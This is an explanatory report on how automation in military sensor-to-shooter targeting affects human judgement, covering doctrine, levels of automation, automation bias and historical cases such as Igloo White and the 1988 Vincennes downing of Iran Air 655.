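# Assumptions about human judgement in automated sensor-to-shooter targeting

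## The sensor-to-shooter chain and the person in it

A sensor-to-shooter chain is the sequence of steps that leads from detecting a possible target to firing at it. The sensor may be a radar, a satellite or a camera on a drone. The shooter may be an aircraft, a gun or a missile battery, often a long way from the sensor. Data links, computers and people connect the two. Soldiers also call the chain the kill chain. Since the 1960s armed forces have used computers to shorten it, largely because so many targets move. A mobile rocket launcher, for example, can fire and drive off within minutes. This makes it a time-sensitive target, which a force must strike within a short period or lose.

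The same armed forces have said that a person would still judge each use of force. That person, the operator, watches, approves or stops what the system proposes or does. The value of the operator's judgement depends on what appears on the screen and how long the operator has to look at it, and both depend on earlier steps in the chain.

### One strike, step by step

The US military divides the chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list began with a 1996 prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth. The Air Force later added "engage" and "assess", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts. The steps now appear in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, which the service's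 index, the *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026), still listed in April 2026.

In a hypothetical strike, the target is a truck-mounted rocket launcher that has fired on an air base from open farmland. It is driving towards a town, where it will disappear among other lorries in about 25 minutes.

In the find step, a radar aircraft picks up a vehicle leaving the launch point. Software suits this work because it can scan every feed at once, continuously, and mark whatever moves or looks like a launcher. People contribute mostly beforehand, when commanders choose the areas to watch and set the criteria that turn a detection into a candidate. This step produces only a potential target for somebody to investigate.

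The fix step has to identify the vehicle and locate it precisely enough to aim at. Staff turn more sensors on it. Software can match the radar return with drone video and intercepted signals, then compute coordinates. A person can look at the video and ask whether the long shape on the flatbed is a launch tube or a load of pipes. Someone also has to decide whether the truck justifies pulling a drone off another job, and estimate how long the truck will stay exposed.

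Tracking means keeping sensors on the truck without a break. A computer can predict the truck's path and hand tracking over from one sensor to the next. If the sensors lose the truck under a motorway bridge, staff may have to fix it again, or even find it again. It is worse if the software picks up a different truck on the far side and keeps tracking. An analyst watching the video may notice the switch, but one who sees only a moving dot will not.

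The target step turns a located truck into a proposed attack. Staff in the air operations centre check the proposal against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force), the list of places that nobody may strike, and the likely harm to civilians nearby. They also choose a weapon and get approval. Software can search a list, model a blast and rank the available aircraft in moments, but people have to judge whether destroying one launcher justifies the risk to the farmhouse beside the road. The U.S. Air Force notes that the target step can take the longest, and that a force can speed it up by doing parts of it at the same time as other steps.

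To engage the target, someone confirms once more that it is hostile and sends the order to the crew of the chosen weapon. A machine can transmit the coordinates and guide the missile. If the crew can see the target, they can still hold fire when they notice something the centre missed.

The last step in the chain is assessment, in which software compares images from before and after the strike, and a person judges whether the wreck is a launcher and whether to strike again. This can take far longer than the strike. After NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, experts had to visit sites to learn whether aircraft had hit real vehicles or decoys, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

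In practice, finding and fixing nearly merge when one armed drone both detects and fires, and the U.S. Air Force accepts that the target and engage steps may then go through without a lengthy approval process. Work can also be divided between people and machines more freely than the step names suggest. Hew (2017), in *New Paths from Sensor to Shooter*, an Australian defence research report, reduces the chain to four activities (measure, track, decide, act) and lets either a person or a machine perform each of them. Hew also explains that the speed of the data link limits where interpretation can happen. An artillery observer can correct a gun's aim in two or three spoken words, but a live map of dots needs a faster link, and video a faster one still. Someone near the sensor therefore has to interpret the scene and pass on a conclusion when the link is slow, while a fast link lets a distant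 person or a program work on the picture itself.

Eshel's *Sensor to Shooter Chains Turn into Kill Webs* describes a 2021 US Army exercise in which four programs worked in sequence. One joined 15 sensors and 19 weapon systems in a single network, another searched the feeds for targets, and a third matched weapons to targets and showed the commander dozens of possible combinations. The commander picked one, the fourth program sent the order, and the target-searching program then assessed the damage. Eshel puts the whole sequence at a few seconds. If those seconds include the commander's choice, the commander cannot have compared many of the options.

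### Boyd's cycle and the pursuit of speed

A force has to be quick to hit a fleeing truck, but that doesn't explain why it would want to go from minutes to seconds in every case. The theory behind that broader goal comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who died in 1997.

Boyd held that anyone in a fight repeatedly observes what is going on, orients (fits what they see to experience, habit and expectation), decides and acts. Each action changes the situation, so they must observe again. This cycle is usually called the OODA loop, after its initials. Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), a posthumous edition of his 1987 briefing slides, contains the core claim that to win, one should operate at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better yet, get inside the adversary's cycle. Boyd advised compressing one's own time and stretching out the adversary's. By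 the time the slower side has seen its enemy, worked out a response and carried it out, the enemy has moved on and the response no longer fits the situation. After a few rounds of this, the slower commander can't form a picture that matches events.

A strike on the invented launcher only has to land before the truck reaches town at 25 minutes, so a strike after 15 minutes works as well as one after 5. A contest of tempo has no such fixed deadline. If the enemy's cycle takes ten minutes, a nine-minute cycle is fast enough only until the enemy gets down to eight. Every minute is therefore worth removing, including the time a person spends thinking.

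Boyd has had a large influence on US planning. Price (2023) writes in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* that thinking based on tempo has dominated American and Western ideas of war since at least the years after Vietnam, and that the OODA loop underpins the Pentagon's current scheme for linking the sensors and weapons of all its services. Official targets for strike times shortened accordingly. In the Kosovo campaign, it sometimes took as little as 12 minutes to go from a new reconnaissance task to a decision and data for the strike aircraft. General John Jumper, then head of the Air Force's combat command, wanted "single-digit minutes" from scan order to bombs on target. By 2022, Eshel described the ultimate goal as strikes within seconds.

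Boyd might not have approved of this emphasis on speed. Price warns against equating speed with victory and points out that US joint planning doctrine allows for a slower pace where that helps. *An agile interlude* (2012) notes that the words "or, better yet" in Boyd's slide distinguish getting inside the enemy's cycle from operating at a faster tempo. The Strategy Bridge's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* argues that the advantage comes from acting at the right time, which may mean waiting. These readings seem right about the theory as a whole, but Boyd also calls in his slides for "quick shoot fire control systems and high speed weapons", which engineers can build and which are easier to specify in a procurement contract than good timing.

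### Approval, veto and full autonomy

"A human in the loop" can describe very different jobs. The usual way of telling them apart is a ten-level scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978 and that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, took further. In simplified wording:

| Level | What the computer does | Name used here |
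|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything | Manual control |
| 2–4 | Lists the options (2), narrows them to a few (3) or suggests one (4) | Decision support |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval mode |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then carries it out | Veto mode |
| 7–10 | Acts by itself and informs the person always (7), on request (8), at its own discretion (9) or not at all (10) | Full autonomy |

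A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides. For most purposes it belongs with approval mode, because nothing happens until that person gives an order. Writers on the subject call approval mode "human in the loop" and veto mode "human on the loop". An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US directive on autonomy in weapons defines the term similarly.

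One weapon can offer several modes. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe the American Patriot air-defence missile, whose crew can set it either to require an operator's approval for each launch or to give the operator about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. These modes are only one level apart on the scale, but if a confused or busy operator does not respond, the launch is stopped in approval mode and goes ahead in veto mode.

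Parasuraman and colleagues also split any task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and gave each stage its own level of automation. This division matters more for targeting than the ten levels do. Debates about human control tend to cover only the selection stage. In the exercise of 2021, software gathered the data, recognised the targets and composed the options. The commander chose among those options, which is level 2 or 3 and suggests considerable control, but had little chance to check how the software had produced them.

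That dependence can lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the lack of it, instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong prompt. For example, the software labels the lorry with the pipes a launcher, and the operator approves the strike although the video would have shown the pipes. An error of omission is missing something because no prompt came. For example, a clinic that opened beside the road last month isn't on the no-strike list yet, so no warning appears and nobody looks. Omissions are harder to study afterwards because the log doesn't record warnings that never appeared. Experiments have measured how often people who review machine recommendations make such errors.

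### Five assumptions

Plans to speed up the chain while keeping a person in charge depend on five assumptions, each with a good argument behind it. The labels are this report's own, and armed forces don't use them.

The accuracy assumption is that what the network shows is correct and current, or that its errors will be flagged. The best argument for it is that different sensors fail in different ways. General Michael Ryan, the Air Force's chief of staff in 2000, expected that overlaying a satellite photograph, an intercepted signal, drone video and a radar image would eliminate or drastically reduce the problem of identification, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. If two sensors are each wrong one time in ten, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred. But the errors are not always independent, because engineers build good decoys to fool several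 sensors at once. Adding sensors also will not correct an outdated database entry. Ryan also wanted commanders to keep "a fair amount of skepticism about the data they get".

The time assumption is that people will use the time machines save to deliberate. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) make this case in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, arguing that machines will greatly speed up observing, orienting and acting, that the decision will benefit directly, and that judgement and professional experience will remain critical to it. This is plausible because people spend much of the delay in a chain waiting for images and retyping coordinates, which involves no judgement.

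In an invented example, the strike on the launcher takes 20 minutes from detection to firing, and human decision accounts for 2 of them, or 10%. Engineers then cut the other 18 minutes to 20 seconds. The chain now takes 2 minutes and 20 seconds, and the same 2 minutes of human decision make up about 86% of it. A commander who believed in the time assumption could now give the operator ten minutes and still fire in about half the original time. A commander who believed in tempo would see one slow component taking up almost the whole chain. Halving the decision time would now shorten the chain by 43%, compared with 5% before the engineers' changes. The person therefore becomes the next thing to speed up, even though they are no slower than before. Simonetti and Tripodi also worry that the quest for speed may remove people from many parts of the process.

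The correction assumption is that a person who can refuse a wrong recommendation will recognise it and refuse it. In its favour, people have information that the software lacks, and they cope better with the unexpected. Cummings and colleagues list brittleness when events are novel among the standard faults of high automation. There is also some experimental support for keeping the last step human. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots who controlled weapon release while a computer located and identified the target responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation. This is evidence of alertness, but noticing that the computer has identified the wrong object is a harder test.

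The capacity assumption is that one person can review more decisions without reviewing them worse. Automation lowers workload in routine operations, and an operator who no longer plots positions by hand has attention to spare. Cummings and colleagues report an experiment in which operators supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles performed significantly worse with 16 missiles at once than with 8 or 12. The result gives the assumption some support, since going from 8 to 12 caused no comparable drop in performance, but it also shows a limit. Cummings and colleagues stress that this limit is hard to predict because it shifts with the task, the tempo and the operator's training.

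A little arithmetic ties these assumptions together. Let N be the number of targets that a system nominates, e the share of them that are wrong, and d the chance that human review catches a wrong one. Then

wrong strikes approved = N × e × (1 − d).

In another example with invented values, 50 of 1,000 nominations (5%) are wrong. If review catches 80% of these errors (d = 0.8), 10 wrong strikes go ahead. If it catches 40%, 30 go ahead. Halving the catch rate triples the number of wrong strikes because the share of errors that review misses rises from 20% to 60%. With the weaker review, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.7% to bring wrong strikes back down to 10.

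In these terms, the accuracy assumption is that e is small, and the correction assumption is that d is close to 1. The capacity assumption is that d stays constant as N grows, and the time assumption implies that d could even rise. A larger N leads to more wrong strikes even if e and d don't change. If 1,000 nominations lead to 10 wrong strikes, 10,000 nominations with the same error rate and equally careful review lead to 100. The formula may also underestimate wrong strikes, because it gives every error the same chance of being caught, whereas the software's errors may well be the ones that look convincing to a person studying the same images.

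The last assumption, about responsibility, is that whoever gives the final approval controls the outcome and can answer for it. An army needs a named person to be responsible for each use of force, and the person who could have refused is the obvious choice. The U.S. Air Force tries to make sure this person is well informed. Its doctrine assigns authority over unplanned strikes to the command post with the best information and direct communications to the weapon's operators, and reserves certain sensitive targets for higher levels of command. This works as long as the approver can see the information the approval is based on. In the launcher strike, the officer who approves can fairly answer for the decision to fire so close to a farmhouse, but hardly for a track that jumped to another truck under the motorway bridge, unless something on the screen showed the jump.

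## Igloo White and the idea of an automated battlefield

The United States tried out several of these assumptions during the Vietnam War with a system the US Air Force called Igloo White. From late 1967 to the end of 1972, American aircraft scattered electronic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and footpaths through the jungle of Laos that trucks used to carry North Vietnam's supplies south. A computer centre in Thailand turned the signals into targets for other aircraft to bomb. The system had to work from a distance because Washington did not allow large numbers of American ground troops into neutral Laos, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* points out. Only small teams of road watchers could observe the trail from the ground.

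In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, suggested a line of barbed wire and mines to slow infiltrators and give aircraft something to attack. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, who had come to think that bombing North Vietnam was failing, took up the proposal. That summer a group of scientists, the Jason study, worked out an electronic version. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the Air Force's official history of the campaign, describes their plan to adapt the acoustic sensors used against submarines, plot where each one landed, relay the signals by aircraft, and bomb where the sensors picked up movement. The scientists expected this to cost about $800 million, not counting the aircraft, and expected North Vietnam to trick the sensors and open new routes. Correll's *Igloo White* puts the number of sensors dropped along the trail at 20,000.

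### From a tremor to a bomb

The example below follows a single detection in the dry season of 1970–71, when the Air Force had more than 800 sensors operating at once. The convoy and its timings are invented, but the equipment and procedure come from Nalty's account.

Some days earlier, a fighter flew straight and level over the road and dropped a string of eight sensors. The seismic sensors buried themselves and now pick up vibration in the ground. The acoustic ones hang in the trees by their parachute lines and transmit sound. The crew fixed the string's position with loran, a radio navigation system, because the standard maps of southern Laos can be wrong by several thousand metres. Every later step depends on this position, and if it is wrong, any truck the sensors detect will appear in the wrong place.

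At nine in the evening the convoy passes the first string of sensors. An aircraft circling overhead picks up the signals and relays them to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom, in north-eastern Thailand. The Air Force wanted to remove the crew from this step too, and converted a light aircraft to fly by remote control. A pilot still sat in it in case the radio link failed, and some 46 people operated and maintained the remote-control equipment. The engines kept failing, and the Air Force gave up remote control in 1971.

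A computer at the centre sorted the signals. Staff also used past sensor data to predict when and where later convoys would travel, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Construction of the Infiltration Surveillance Center Begins*. The centre opened with two IBM 360/65 machines, which the same source describes as "the most powerful computers available at the time", but budget cuts in 1970 left it with one.

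The next step is to predict the convoy's position. Suppose a second string lies 3 kilometres down the road and the convoy reaches it at 9.12. The convoy is therefore moving at about 15 kilometres an hour, and should reach a surveyed aiming point 5 kilometres further on at 9.32. The centre sends the coordinates and the time to the strike aircraft. If the trucks slow to 12 kilometres an hour after the second string, they will still be a kilometre short of the aiming point when the bombs land. They may also have turned onto a side road that isn't on any American map. The Air Force lengthened its groups of strings to get a better estimate of convoys' average speed and to notice when a convoy disappeared partway along.

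By 1970 the centre directed strike aircraft itself only in a night operation called Commando Bolt. Otherwise it sent advisories to other commands and to the crews of gunships (transport aircraft with guns firing out of the side). General William McBride, who had once run the centre's parent unit, inspected it that season and judged that it was tracking vehicles with a delay of less than five minutes, and that only "eyeball observation" would be quicker. This procedure used the speed to meet the convoy at the aiming point. A long check would have let the convoy drive past that point, so the time assumption was unlikely to hold.

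People took part in every step, but they could check very different things. An analyst at Nakhon Phanom could switch on a microphone and listen for engines or voices, which was a far better check than looking at a row of dots. But the acoustic sensors picked up sound from all directions and from as far as a kilometre away, so the analyst had to know the terrain and the road network to locate a truck. Sound also did not establish whose truck it was. When discussing how to monitor a ceasefire, General Lucius Clay, by 1972 the commander of Pacific Air Forces, doubted that sensors could separate friendly, enemy and neutral traffic. The problem had been easier to ignore during the bombing, because the Air Force could treat traffic on the trail as hostile.

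A controller directing a strike could compare one string of sensors with the next, but both gave the same kind of signal. A fighter crew bombing a set of coordinates at night could mainly confirm that they had reached them. Gunship crews, by contrast, could search for the trucks before firing, using infrared, low-light television and a detector for engine ignition, though haze and tree cover often hindered the search. Forward air controllers, who looked for targets from light aircraft, and other aircrews on patrol still supplied more information about the trail than the advanced sensors did.

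The correction assumption therefore held in some aircraft but not in others. A fighter crew could refuse but saw almost nothing that could have given them a reason to. The responsibility assumption also requires that the crew controlled the outcome, which is hard to argue when the target was chosen using signals that only the centre had received. General Alton Slay, who ran Air Force operations in the theatre, later said he did not think anyone could prove that Commando Bolt had "killed a single truck".

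### The truck count

Air Force headquarters in Saigon claimed 46,000 trucks destroyed or damaged over four dry seasons. The 1970–71 season accounted for more than 19,000 of these, even after the Air Force reconsidered its criteria and took 1,500 off the total.

The best check Nalty reports on these figures took place the season before. Reconnaissance jets flew over selected stretches of road at dawn to photograph trucks that crews had reported hitting overnight. In the first six weeks, the photographs confirmed 7 of 103 reported kills, or about 7%. The other reports could still have been true, because crews may have given the wrong coordinates, bad weather sometimes delayed the flights for a day or more, and the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks into the jungle. The Air Force accepted these reasonable explanations and did not change its total. But that made the test one-sided, since a photograph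 of an empty road would not count against a claim.

Crews had trouble seeing the results of their strikes. The B-57G, a bomber equipped to hunt trucks at night, was credited with destroying 363 of the 565 trucks it attacked during a trial. In most cases, no wreckage remained on the road to confirm the kill. The crew switched off the bomber's television camera as the bomb exploded, because the flash would have damaged it, so the camera could not record the hit. The Air Force considered having a gunship film the strikes but dropped the idea because the two aircraft might collide in the dark.

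North Vietnam's imports are another rough check on the Air Force's count. The country acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, and its total for the three years was less than the number the Air Force claimed in the following dry season alone. The figures could both be right, since North Vietnam already had trucks and could repair damaged ones, which might then be hit again. In that case, the count is a poor measure of how many trucks North Vietnam had left. Orders rose steeply in 1971, but Nalty thinks Hanoi was more likely stocking up for its 1972 offensive than replacing heavy losses, since 80% of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before the attack.

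The sensors' own count of trucks moving along the trail could not settle the matter either. Suppose a string of sensors registers a convoy, aircraft bomb the predicted point, and the next string registers nothing. The bombs may have destroyed the trucks, but the drivers may also have stopped or taken a bypass, or the sensors further on may have failed. The record at the centre looks the same in every case. Counting ten thousand such events instead of ten doesn't help, because each one is ambiguous in the same way. To find out how often the sensors were right, someone had to compare their readings with independent evidence, such as a photograph or a report from a person watching the road.

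In the spring of 1971 the centre placed 44 ignition detectors alongside existing acoustic or seismic sensors, and their readings matched about 80% of the time. This is decent evidence that the sensors were responding to something real, but the ignition detectors could not pick up diesel engines and registered lightning as ignition.

The North Vietnamese also deceived the sensors. Major General Dinh Duc Thieu, who ran North Vietnam's military supply service, recalled that his side could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run because the plane dived more gently and whatever it released fell more slowly. When troops knew roughly where the sensors were, they could destroy them, drive around them or play them a recording of truck noises. Nobody has established how often they played recordings, but the possibility makes the count less reliable. A recording that fooled a microphone would add a convoy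 to the record, and perhaps a few kills if the site was then bombed. Using several types of sensor helps guard against this, because a recording of truck noises doesn't reproduce the electrical signal from a truck's spark plugs.

Mixing sensor types could not help on roads that had no sensors. In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery, and Clay asked how his forces had missed "so many of the enemy tanks, trucks, and artillery" beforehand. C. V. Sturdevant, one of his analysts, answered that the sensors had not failed, but that the Air Force had wrongly assumed they covered the road network adequately, when they covered only the roads it knew about. In this very large error of omission, the unwatched routes produced no warning, and the estimates left out whatever had travelled along them. For the accuracy assumption, this means that the network could be right about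 most of what it showed and still badly mislead its users, because nothing flagged what was missing.

### Westmoreland's battlefield of the future

General William Westmoreland proposed extending the idea to land war in general before any of this evidence was available. He had commanded US forces in Vietnam until 1968 and was by then the Army's chief of staff. In October 1969, in *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he told an audience of the Army's supporters that enemy forces would be "located, tracked, and targeted almost instantaneously" by data links, computers and automated fire control. He expected this to take no more than ten years.

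Westmoreland's argument began with the Army's difficulty in finding the enemy. It had arrived in Vietnam with plenty of helicopters and firepower but had ended up using much of its infantry just to search. Sensors designed for the infiltration routes had worked in tests, and in 1967 the Army had made plans to use them across the battlefield. He reasoned that a commander who always knew where the enemy was and could bring fire down at once would no longer need large forces to pin the enemy in place, so machines could save manpower in war as they did in factories. He expected Americans to applaud developments that would "replace wherever possible the man with the machine".

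Westmoreland still saw a large role for people. Commanders would make the decisions, and the system would help them make "sound and timely" ones. Mobile troops would surround the enemy, block his escape or push him into a position where he made a better target. Westmoreland also said the Army would still need skilled and motivated soldiers, and he admitted that the infantry was still bearing the brunt of the fighting in Vietnam. He divided the Army's work into finding the enemy, destroying him and supporting the forces that did so. He did not list confirming that the sensors had in fact found the enemy as a separate task, leaving it implicit in "finding".

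That omission matters because Westmoreland also counted on first shots being almost certain to hit. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the targets on the screen are real and that weapons hit 95% of what they aim at. Then 57% of the shots destroy a real target. Weapons that never missed would raise this only to 60%, and they would also hit every false target. That is harmless if the target is a tape recorder in a tree, but much worse if it is a farmer's lorry. On the trail, the Air Force had gained a great deal of practice at hitting coordinates but far too little at finding out what had been there.

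### A fantasy of control or an early success

Historians still disagree about what Igloo White was. Paul Edwards, in *The Closed World*, reads it as a fantasy of control. Seymour Deitchman, a defence scientist who worked on the system, defends much of its technical record. He accepts that it was not a complete success, but argues that it affected the course of the war and anticipated important features of today's American forces.

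Some good evidence supports Deitchman. The sensors got better with each generation, and they helped the Marines hold their besieged base at Khe Sanh in 1968, where the area to watch was small and the defenders could respond at once. The United States also lost far fewer aircraft in the campaign over Laos than in the bombing of North Vietnam. Colonel Herman Gilster, a wartime Air Force analyst, argued that the amount of cargo getting through fell sharply in the last two dry seasons. He thought Hanoi may have invaded in 1972 because its stocks in the South were running down, which would mean the bombing worked better than the invasion made it seem.

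Other insiders were less impressed. Thomas Thayer, who ran the Pentagon research agency's office for analysing the war, estimated that more than two-thirds of the cargo that started down the trail reached the battlefield. George Keegan, a former Air Force intelligence chief in the theatre, thought that air power could impede perhaps 10 to 15% of the enemy's supplies, and said he had never expected much more. The surveillance equipment, guided bombs and aircraft modifications cost over $2 billion, plus about $200 million a year to run. Nalty concludes that the airmen had been trying "to do the impossible", and that the campaign made the war more expensive for North Vietnam without weakening its resolve.

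In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) come closer to Edwards's view. They call the project "at best, mildly successful, and easily spoofed", and treat it as an early case of a habit that continued into the networked warfare of the 1990s and after, in which armed forces build a digital picture of the enemy from whatever they can measure and then treat that picture as the enemy. This description fits the truck count well but the sensors less well, since many of them did detect real trucks, and analysts such as Sturdevant knew quite precisely what the sensors had missed and why.

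So Deitchman can be right about the devices while Edwards is right about commanders' confidence in them. The evidence favours Edwards on the larger question of whether better technology would have closed the gap. Sturdevant thought that sensors could have detected the 1972 build-up, but only if reconnaissance had first found most of the hidden roads and the Air Force had then planted many more sensors and enlarged the centre to handle the signals. He judged that the loss of life and the expense would have been prohibitive.

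## Operators in automated air defence: Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

The computers at Nakhon Phanom could send an aircraft to a point on a road, but its crew still had to release the bombs. Air defence was the first field in which armed forces let a machine fire by itself, mostly because there is so little time to respond. A hypothetical missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second would hit a ship 50 seconds after the ship's radar first detected it 15 kilometres away. If the crew took 20 seconds to agree on what it was and another 10 to get permission to shoot, the ship's own missile would have 20 seconds to launch and reach it. Several such missiles at once would probably overwhelm the crew, while a computer can deal with them in parallel.

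It also helped that some of the targets were easy to describe to a computer. A ballistic missile falls along a path that no airliner could fly, but a lorry carrying ammunition looks like any other lorry.

The American Patriot missile system inherited its automatic mode from a system with this kind of simple task. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the mode to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s. Once someone had authorised Safeguard to engage, its computer would run the battle at the edge of space. Few people would have worried about a stray shot there during a nuclear war. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where aircraft also fly.

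Patriot's semi-automatic mode is an approval mode, and its automatic mode is a veto mode. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence what the computer does. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use this mode. Crews did use it in the 1991 Gulf War, because shooting down Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles was too fast and complicated for a person to control step by step. Some crews reported near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and in Hawley's account the Army came to trust the automatic mode far too much.

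The settings of Aegis, the US Navy's system for tracking and engaging many aircraft and missiles at once, are harder to describe. The Navy's main public account of Aegis in combat is Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry into the loss of an Iranian airliner, and the released version omits the section on the system's settings. That inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), does show that the ship's rapid-fire gun for last-ditch defence was in automatic mode, restrained by a "hold fire" order. But to fire the long-range missiles, a supervisor had to confirm the order and press a button, and the captain had to turn a key. The computer didn't choose the airliner as a target, and it could not have fired those missiles without several people agreeing.

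### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, some of which had fired on the ship's helicopter. Captain Will Rogers ran the battle from the ship's control room, the combat information centre. He also had reasons to expect an air attack. Intelligence had warned of one around the American holiday on 4 July. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used, and in April Iranian fighters had taken off from there during a clash with American ships.

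Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late. The Vincennes's radar picked it up at once, 47 nautical miles away and heading towards the ship. An operator followed procedure and labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The airliner's transponder, a radio that answers electronic requests for identification, was sending code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The ship's identification supervisor looked up the flight in the airline timetable, which listed its departure as 9:50.

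At 10:19 the crew began warning the aircraft on a military distress frequency, and a minute later on the civilian one. They got no answer. Fogarty thought the pilot probably wasn't listening to the civilian channel, since he was busy with the climb and talking to two sets of air traffic controllers. The warnings also gave a course, speed and altitude but didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

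Also at 10:20, the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code, which only military aircraft use, and announced a possible F-14. Another operator put that label on the large screen in front of the captain. At about the same time, one of the ship's two main guns jammed. To keep the other gun pointed at the boats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

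At 10:21 Rogers told his commander in Bahrain that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. An officer in the control room saw it climbing slowly, jumped up and said it was possibly commercial. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

The aircraft came within 20 miles of the ship at 10:22. Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected none of the radar signals he would expect from a fighter. During the next minute, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped manage the air picture, began to report that it was descending. Rogers turned the key just after 10:24. Two missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship and killed all 290 people on board.

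The system's tapes gave Fogarty's team a second-by-second record, which they compared with what the crew remembered.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's computer (feet) | What members of the crew remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | 9,000, with a military code |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | 8,000 and descending |
| 10:22 | 20 | About 10,000 | 9,000; another man said it had begun to descend |
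| 10:23 | 15 | 11,000 | 11,000; another man said 7,700 |
| 10:24, launch | 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 and descending; others said 7,800 or 6,000–7,000 |
| 10:24, impact | 8 | 13,500 | 7,000 |

The aircraft climbed throughout, and the crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw it climbing. Crew members on the Vincennes correctly gave its altitude in radio warnings as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and finally 10,000, shortly before others on board reported that it was diving.

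### Where the F-14 and the dive came from

The military code was probably genuine but belonged to a different aircraft. To query a transponder, the identification supervisor had to select a target and set the distance from which his equipment would accept replies. When he selected the airliner, he set that distance to Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The marker on his screen followed the airliner towards the ship, but the equipment still accepted replies from the airport, where a parked military aircraft could answer. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal as far as the ship. The main computer never attached the military code to the airliner, and a second query returned only the Mode III reply, but by then the F-14 label was on the big screen.

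Track numbers could also have caused confusion. American ships shared their tracks over a data link, which gave each track a number. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as 4474, and the number then changed to 4131. At 10:22 one of the ship's operators opened track 4474 for five seconds, which showed an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Fogarty concluded that no mix-up had occurred on the link, because 4131 never stood for two aircraft at once. However, someone could still have looked up the old number and mistaken the distant aircraft for the airliner. That might explain why the Vincennes later reported its target's speed as 445 knots when the computer had it at about 380. It wouldn't explain the reported dive, since the distant aircraft was at 11,900 feet.

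Fogarty asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain the reported dive. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the tactical information coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14 on an attack run and unintentionally distorted what he saw to fit. The crew's experience encouraged this, because in the previous month American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and only 2 were airliners. Sailors who had learned from those challenges would expect the next aircraft that didn't answer to be military, even though a single control centre in the region handled about 1,775 commercial flights in one week.

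Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have called out only the range, or mixed up range and altitude on his display. When the airliner was 12 miles away it was at 12,370 feet, so its range in miles was almost the same number as its altitude in thousands of feet. After that the range fell while the altitude rose, so anyone who took "eleven, ten, nine" for altitudes would have pictured a steep dive. The two explanations fit together quite well, because a listener who expects an attack is less likely to ask which number he has heard.

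The supervisor of the air controllers remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at 6 miles. The airliner was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea. Some of the descent in the table may therefore be a real descent that people later remembered as happening before the launch. The tapes also could not show what Rogers and the officers beside him had on their screens.

The admirals and generals who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. He noted that the officer advising Rogers on the air threat could have checked the altitude on a display directly in front of him but said he had "reacted to people" he trusted. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that a correct altitude would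 have settled the question. The aircraft had left a military airfield, was coming straight at the ship and did not answer, and between 20 and 30 seconds passed from the first report of descent to the order to fire. Crowe is right that an F-14 could also have climbed. But Fogarty found that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on the computer alone, and the captain of the Sides, watching the same aircraft from about 18 miles away, judged that it was not a threat, partly because it wasn't heading for his ship. Crowe's explanation relies heavily on the fact that it was heading for Rogers's.

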